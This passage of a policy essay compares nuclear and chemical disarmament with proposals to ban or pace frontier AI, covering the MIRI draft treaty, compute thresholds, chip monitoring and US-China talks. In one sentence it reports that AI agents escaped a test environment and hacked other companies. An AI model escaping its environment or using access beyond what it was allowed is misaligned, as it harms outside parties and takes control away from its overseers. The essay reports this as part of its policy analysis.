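Close calls provide some further evidence. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and reported it as one. He was right, but he could not be certain. Egeland cites research concluding that the world has avoided nuclear war partly through "sheer luck". *Nuclear Complacency* (2025), Carnegie Council and the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's report of an expert meeting, instead credits "prudential judgment" with preventing catastrophe. Petrov's decision could support either view. Another officer might have passed on the warning, though Soviet leaders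 might still have waited for confirmation.

Luck considerably weakens the claim about non-use, but not the claim about cuts, because governments did dismantle the warheads. It doesn't prove that abolition would have been safer, since a disarmed world would have had its own crises and false alarms. But it makes relying on deterrence indefinitely look riskier than the record since 1945 suggests.

### Evidence that could separate the two claims

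The two claims imply different outcomes when the managed regime weakens. If the regime prevents abolition by satisfying the demand for action, more governments should move towards a ban as it declines. Arsenals should grow, and states should rely on them more, if the regime restrains the nuclear-armed states.

In recent years three NPT review conferences have failed and New START has expired, which provides an early test. So far the evidence favours the defenders of the managed regime. The number of usable warheads is rising, several allies want more nuclear protection, and the prohibition treaty has almost stopped gaining members. The critics can reply that frustration with the NPT helped produce the prohibition treaty, and that a few bad years are too short a test. Their case would be much stronger if an American ally joined the prohibition treaty after concluding that arms control had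 failed.

Government archives could also help, particularly if they showed officials proposing a limit to avoid a serious demand for elimination. But such motives will often be mixed. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as three aims of negotiation, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued a combination of them in the ABM Treaty. At Reykjavik, talks about abolition helped to produce agreements on limits, which is the opposite of the sequence the critics describe.

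The managed regime has probably made it easier for governments to postpone disarmament, but there is little evidence that they would have disarmed without it. Egeland himself thinks arms control hinders abolition by supporting the idea that possession is acceptable, but also helps it by reducing the size and influence of the industry that resists further cuts.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

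Governments have eliminated large stocks of another weapon of mass destruction under inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons. In 2023, the organisation that carries out the convention announced that its inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304.34 tonnes that members had declared (OPCW, 2023).

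Russia and the United States held nearly all of the declared chemical weapons. Russia declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000 (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). The United States was supposed to destroy its stockpile within ten years but took 26, partly because people living near the sites objected to the army's plan to burn the chemicals. Workers destroyed the last declared US munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. By then 193 states had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not.

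The United States, Russia and India all gave up their declared chemical weapons but kept their nuclear ones, though they faced the same rivals and much the same domestic politics. General factors such as mistrust between Washington and Moscow therefore cannot fully explain the different outcomes. Four conditions differed between the two cases.

| Condition | Chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
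| Military value | Limited against troops with masks and protective suits | Can destroy cities and deter invasion |
| Substitutes | Conventional and nuclear weapons | None that their owners consider equivalent |
| Stigma before the ban | Strong since the First World War | Strong against use, much weaker against possession |
| Inspection | Inspectors could watch the destruction; a small hidden stock would not decide a major war | Warhead designs are secret; a small hidden stock could be decisive |

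When the US finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2023, the government called the stockpile "obsolete" in an editorial published by VOA. That would have been harder to say during the Cold War, when both superpowers claimed to need chemical weapons for deterrence. But by the 1990s an American president could give them up and still have other ways to retaliate against a chemical attack, including nuclear weapons. To that extent, nuclear deterrence made chemical disarmament easier.

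Stigma mattered but worked slowly. Gas killed and maimed many soldiers in the First World War, and This Is Beirut notes that people widely condemned it afterwards. Governments banned its use in 1925, yet the United States and the Soviet Union then built enormous stocks. This fits Egeland's conclusion that a weapon must become stigmatised before states will give it up. It also suggests that stigma is not enough while the states that own the weapon still think they need it.

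The convention has not prevented all cheating. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators found that it used chemical weapons repeatedly between 2013 and 2018. Many governments also accuse Russia, a member since 1997, of using them in assassinations. These violations killed people and damaged the convention, but they did not give either government power over its rivals, and other members did not rebuild their own stocks in response. Members of a nuclear ban would find it much harder to stay disarmed after discovering that one of them had kept a few warheads.

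The politics of the two treaties also differed, because the largest owners of chemical weapons helped to write the convention. The agreement to destroy chemical weapons came 68 years after the ban on using them, which might give supporters of the prohibition treaty some encouragement. But by then Washington and Moscow had already decided that they could do without chemical weapons, and neither has decided that about its nuclear arsenal.

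## What the nuclear record suggests about banning frontier AI

Washington and Moscow had decided that they could do without chemical weapons, but neither governments nor companies have decided that about frontier AI. People who want to restrain it also disagree about what to ask for. Some want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform all humans at most mental tasks. Others have called for a pause in training, or for preparations that would let governments slow development later.

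### A ban, a pause or a slower pace

The best-known call for a ban is a one-sentence statement that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement was not another call for a temporary pause. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call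 for a Prohibition*, 2026). The statement has the same gap as Article VI of the NPT. It gives a goal but does not say which governments must act or who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a starker case for stopping in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team published a full draft treaty that November in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The treaty would bind states, beginning with the United States and China, and require them to control every developer on their territory. The halt could last decades. Scher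 and colleagues suggest lifting it after researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and agree that their methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no leading lab did. Later that year *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium through a limit on computing power, drawing on principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies have occasionally paused on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two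 other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced it to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause applied only to OpenAI, which could end it at any time.

A week after that disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but were not yet asking anyone to do so. The blogger Zvi reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, along with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Soares thought the letter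 was still "softpedaling".

Two appeals in September went further. In a text posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

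| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | All AI labs | At least six months would have to pass |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Member states and all developers on their territory | Proven alignment methods, controls on misuse, a monitored joint project |
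| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nobody yet | Nothing to end until governments agree on limits |
| State lawmakers' appeal, September 2026 | Companies that agree to a framework | Safety research overtaking the race for capability |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Companies that commit themselves, later governments | No fixed condition in the company pledges |

The superintelligence statement and the MIRI draft resemble nuclear abolition, although both allow for the ban to end eventually. The 2026 proposals are closer to arms control, and a government could support all of them while expecting AI to keep advancing.

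### What governments have agreed

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected the two countries to keep competing. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors.

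The two presidents discussed AI again around the Shenzhen summit in November. According to The Korea Times, Trump told NBC that they thought guardrails were a good thing. Asked what minimal guardrails would involve, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

None of this limits what either country may train. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 did not limit weapons either, and SALT I, which did, came nine years later. If AI companies are right about how soon AI research will be automated, nine years may be too long to wait.

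### Consent

A serious weakness of the prohibition treaty is that the states with nuclear weapons stayed out. Scher and colleagues' proposal avoids this by starting with the United States and China. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries, if not enforced elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else reached the frontier. Washington and Moscow, by contrast, could dismantle tens of thousands of warheads without worrying that a smaller nuclear power such as France would overtake them.

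An AI ban has one large advantage over nuclear abolition. As far as anyone knows, superintelligence does not exist, so no government would have to give it up or justify doing so to voters. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent, since it prohibited the weapons before armies had come to depend on them. But that protocol bans only use and transfer, not testing. Governments also expect far more from AI than they did from blinding lasers, which were never going to decide a war.

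Companies would have to give up large training runs immediately. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training that takes more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train successors on the same scale. As training runs grow each year, companies would have more to give up.

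Governments may also come to rely on AI well before anyone builds a superintelligence. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, had shown that AI models were "tools of global and national strategic consequence". In each failed effort at nuclear abolition, the countries that had the weapons relied on them for something the proposals gave them no other way to do. If armies and intelligence agencies come to depend on frontier models in the same way, their consent to a ban will be harder to get, which is a good argument for negotiating early.

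Another difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter, whereas it's hard to imagine the makers of the Minuteman missile endorsing a plan to slow missile production. The companies' support is real, but the letter doesn't require them to do anything. Zvi quotes a count in which about 4 per cent of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, though many senior people had, and he noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might be better off slowing down but none wants to do it alone. Nuclear-armed states have similarly endorsed abolition as a goal for when others are ready.

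### What a cheat would gain

Ten hidden warheads would be very valuable in a disarmed world, and their owner could be confident of controlling them. A government that secretly built a superintelligence might lose control of it. Suppose it gains W if it keeps control and loses C if it does not, and puts the chance of losing control at q. Its expected gain is

G = (1 − q) × W − q × C.

As with hidden warheads, the expected loss from cheating exceeds the expected gain if the chance of timely detection is above G / (G + L), where L is the loss from getting caught. The table assumes W = 100, C = 1,000 and L = 10.

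| Government's estimate of q | Expected gain (G) | Chance of detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78 | 89% |
| 5% | 45 | 82% |
| 10% | −10 | No detection needed |

With these numbers, a government that puts the risk above about 9 per cent would not build a superintelligence even without inspections. If governments put the risk lower, inspectors would need to be nearly as good as they would have to be in a world without nuclear weapons. Expert opinion does not settle which side of that threshold governments would be on, since according to Soares some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others at over 90 per cent.

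An AI ban might therefore need less policing than a nuclear one, but only if the leading governments believed the warnings. Scher and colleagues describe the incentive to cheat as illusory because everyone would lose the race, but a leader who disagreed would still be tempted. A government could also cheat by building a better model for espionage or cyberattacks while stopping well short of superintelligence, with much less danger to itself.

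A country could also break out of an AI ban quickly. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their AI chips and use them for permitted work under supervision. They acknowledge that a country could expel the inspectors and begin forbidden training with the chips it already had. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but the world would lose the ordinary uses of AI in the meantime. Jonathan Schell wanted former nuclear powers to keep the ability to rearm to deter cheating. With AI, the same arrangement would favour whichever country broke the ban first if a small lead in capability could grow rapidly.

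To discourage withdrawal, the MIRI draft would require a year's notice, during which the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. MIRI could find no precedent for a requirement this strong. It also mentions that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres, allowing either country to shut down the other's chips permanently. The switches would give the requirement some force, but it is unclear whether either military would accept them.

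### Counting chips and counting warheads

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found plausible similarities between nuclear and AI inspections. Inspectors in both must check companies as well as governments, protect secrets, deal with well-funded cheats and keep track of items that also have civilian uses. The main difference was that governments cared less about AI security than about nuclear security, and would probably accept less intrusion for it. Baker expected this to change if the risks became more pressing. The events of 2026 suggest that it has begun to, though no government has yet opened its data centres to a rival's inspectors.

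Large AI systems require a lot of physical equipment. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to print them. Two or three companies dominate the supply of memory chips. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, much as the IAEA follows nuclear material. China's growing chip industry is a partial exception.

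| | Warheads | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Government complexes in nine countries | A few private suppliers, mostly in American allies and Taiwan |
| Hiding a large stock | Easy once the fissile material exists | Hard, because large data centres need a lot of power |
| Hiding a small stock | Easy | Probably easy below about 100 chips |
| How long a hidden stock stays useful | Decades, since plutonium lasts | A few years, as better chips replace it |
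| Secrets at risk | Weapon designs | Customer data, trade secrets, military work |
| Copying the finished product | Needs more fissile material | Costs almost nothing |

Intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips, according to Scher and colleagues, but it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000. The MIRI draft would nevertheless require monitoring of any group with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit follows from how much training such a group could do. Sixteen H100s running efficiently perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so reaching 10²² FLOP, the level at which supervision would begin, takes

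10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week.

Reaching the prohibited level of 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, or two years. That is slow enough to discourage most cheats.

But the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year as researchers find better methods. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a model that now takes two years to train on sixteen unmonitored chips would take a week. Anthropic expects the same trend and has proposed that regulators eventually measure capabilities instead of using computing thresholds, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Nuclear inspectors have never faced such a rapid decline in the material they monitor. Better designs have reduced the plutonium needed for a bomb, but four more years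 of research would not reduce it a hundredfold.

Measuring an AI model's capability is harder than counting computing operations. The paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts on either side can check. No comparable test for AI can reveal a harmful outcome before it happens. A warhead is known to be dangerous, so an inspector only has to establish that it is genuine. At a data centre, an inspector can confirm that there are 5,000 chips and how much power they are drawing, but not that the model running on them is harmless.

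Detecting the training of a new model is also easier than checking what an existing one is doing. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could fit cables that are too slow for training but fast enough to run finished models. Scher and colleagues relied on this in 2025, when they thought existing models were probably not capable enough to speed up AI research substantially. They warned that once models could do so, inspectors would have to monitor use as well as training. Eight months later, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, so the 2025 draft may already be out of date on this point.

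Finished models are the hardest thing to control. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers had released many of them publicly, and anyone could keep a copy on an ordinary storage drive. No inspection can recover those copies. The MIRI draft would only limit how much people could retrain them, to 10²³ FLOP. The nuclear equivalent would be a world where every country could already have some plutonium, and inspectors could control only the equipment for making it more dangerous.

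Under the MIRI draft, inspecting a suspected secret site would require the agreement of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues kept the kind of veto that Baruch had wanted to rule out in 1946, presumably because neither country would join otherwise. They rely instead on each government's own intelligence services and on whistle-blowers, who would have a right to asylum. As a last resort, any member could attack a violator's data centres. That threat might work against a small country, but enforcement between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, would ultimately depend on nuclear deterrence.

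### Where research ends and development begins

At Reykjavik the two sides could not agree on whether SDI testing had to stay in the laboratory. The MIRI draft has to draw a similar line between permitted AI research and work that brings superintelligence closer.

Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a model to design new drugs, using 5 × 10²² FLOP. The draft encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general abilities. Because the run exceeds 10²² FLOP, the company must submit its code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Up to this point, the rules are clear and more precise than anything proposed in 1986.

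During smaller experiments, the company's researchers then find a training method that needs only a third as much computing. The draft restricts improvements to general-purpose training that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required", but does not put a number on "dramatically". The Chinese government might say the method is for molecules, and the Americans might reply that it would work just as well for a general-purpose model. Both could be right, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers developed in 2017 mainly for machine translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computing needed for training by a factor of about seven.

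A technical body would rule on such questions, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions. Its director could tighten the definition of restricted research immediately, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. If the two governments deadlocked, the one with the stricter reading could block runs above 10²² FLOP, because its inspectors could refuse approval, but the other could continue smaller experiments and work on paper, which need no approval.

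This would solve part of the "laboratory" problem. A numerical limit leaves much less to argue about than the phrase "permitted by the ABM Treaty", and a standing body could deal with disputes before they became a crisis between leaders. But the most important discoveries might come from small experiments, where the draft relies on vague words such as "significantly" and "materially". The line between permitted and banned research would also be harder to police than in 1986. Reagan had said that SDI researchers must eventually "go outdoors", and Soviet satellites would have been able to see a test in space. AI researchers may never need to leave the laboratory, because an experiment there could directly produce a dangerous model.

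The MIRI draft would rely on monitoring researchers to check small-scale research. Inspectors could interview them and track where they worked. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and a few hundred of them may be essential. Governments could probably monitor that many people for a time, though this would infringe somewhat on civil liberties. Monitoring would become harder as more people learned the methods and AI systems did more of the work.

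### Allies and suppliers

No government has yet promised its allies AI protection comparable to extended deterrence, so one of the main obstacles to nuclear abolition is much weaker for an AI ban. Allies matter more as suppliers. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan make equipment and components that everyone else needs, and would have to let inspectors into their factories. Taiwan is especially awkward because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA, which inspects Taiwanese nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

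Other countries would also have reason to resent the terms. Under the MIRI draft, they could attend review conferences and suggest amendments, but the United States and China would decide. Countries that stayed out would lose access to new AI chips. But unlike the NPT, the draft would hold the two leading powers to the same training limits as everyone else. It would also offer members supervised use of AI, much as the NPT offers civil nuclear technology. That could make the bargain easier to accept, at least for countries with no realistic hope of reaching the frontier.

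### Opposition at home

Industry would probably oppose a ban on frontier AI more strongly than it has opposed nuclear abolition. Governments are the only customers for warheads, and contractors can earn as much from maintaining a small arsenal as from maintaining a large one. AI companies have invested expecting better models to bring in more revenue, and millions of people already use their products. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and require the United States to give up its lead.

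American law adds further obstacles. Scher and colleagues note that the government could seize privately owned chips but would have to pay for them. Since 1946, the government has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is compatible with free speech. A similar rule for AI research would cover far more people. Even a voluntary slowdown might break competition law, as Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned when he signed the employees' letter.

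The restraint that some developers support is also limited. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants developers of the most capable models to publish risk reports every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire independent evaluators. These measures would add oversight but would not cap how capable models could become.

In a poll released by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Global Zero's 2008 poll found even wider American support for eliminating nuclear weapons, but that support had little effect on policy. Public opinion could have more influence on AI policy, because people encounter AI at work and at home, while nuclear weapons are mostly out of sight.

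### Including the leading powers from the start

One reading of the nuclear record is that a ban will not work unless the leading powers help write it. The prohibition treaty and the success of the Chemical Weapons Convention both support this. The argument is even stronger for AI, because a treaty among countries without frontier developers would restrict almost nothing. Its supporters could hope only to stigmatize frontier AI, and stigma has not yet led to the removal of any nuclear warheads.

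Participation by the leading powers is clearly not enough, as the failures of 1946 and 1986 showed. Leading powers also write rules that suit themselves, as the vetoes in the MIRI draft show. Smaller states can still be useful before the leading powers are ready. Mexico and others put the disarmament promise into the NPT, and a country such as the Netherlands has far more influence over AI chips than Mexico had over warheads.

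### Buying time

The nuclear record can also be read as showing that careful management can hold off disaster for decades, even if it never leads to abolition. Supporters of this reading can point to the deep cuts in arsenals after Reykjavik and to the absence of nuclear war, which may be partly luck. The case for slowing AI is similar. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, wrote that the United States and China would be enough to begin a slowdown.

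Extra time could be more valuable for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because researchers might use it to make the technology safe. Zvi quotes one observer who used to think slowing down was pointless but now believes that six extra months "might decide how this goes", because AI tools have made safety researchers much faster. The closest nuclear equivalent is SDI, which Reagan hoped would make nuclear weapons obsolete, but it never produced a working system.

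Critics of the managed nuclear regime think it satisfied the demand for action without bringing abolition closer, and Soares makes a similar complaint about the employees' letter. This objection seems weaker for AI at present, because a ban and a slowdown would both require governments to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. Scher and colleagues themselves list chip tracking, better hardware security and an American-Chinese hotline among the measures governments could begin now. Work on these tools could delay a ban only if governments treated it as a reason not to set limits.

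### A risk that may not hold steady

The strongest reason to distrust the analogy is that nuclear danger has changed slowly compared with AI. A warhead from 1986 is about as destructive as one from today, whereas AI systems already help to build better AI systems. If this speeds up progress, the risk could rise each year even under a regime that worked well at first.

The difference matters a great deal over just a few years. The table starts with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in the first year.

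| Risk in later years | Chance of no catastrophe in 5 years | In 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves each year | 98% | 98% |
| Stays the same | 95% | 93% |
| Doubles each year | 72% | 18% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Safety research might advance faster than capabilities, as the state lawmakers hope. But the nuclear record comes almost entirely from conditions like those in the middle row, where a government could postpone the hard decisions for a decade without making them much harder. Under the conditions in the bottom row, a regime that supervised AI without limiting its capabilities would fail within a few years.

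The speed of AI progress favours a ban over slower forms of management, but it also makes a ban harder to maintain. Each improvement in training methods would weaken the limits on computing power, so governments would have to keep lowering them, against the interests of their own companies. The parties to the NPT have never amended it, whereas an AI treaty might need new limits every year. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would have to agree on each one.
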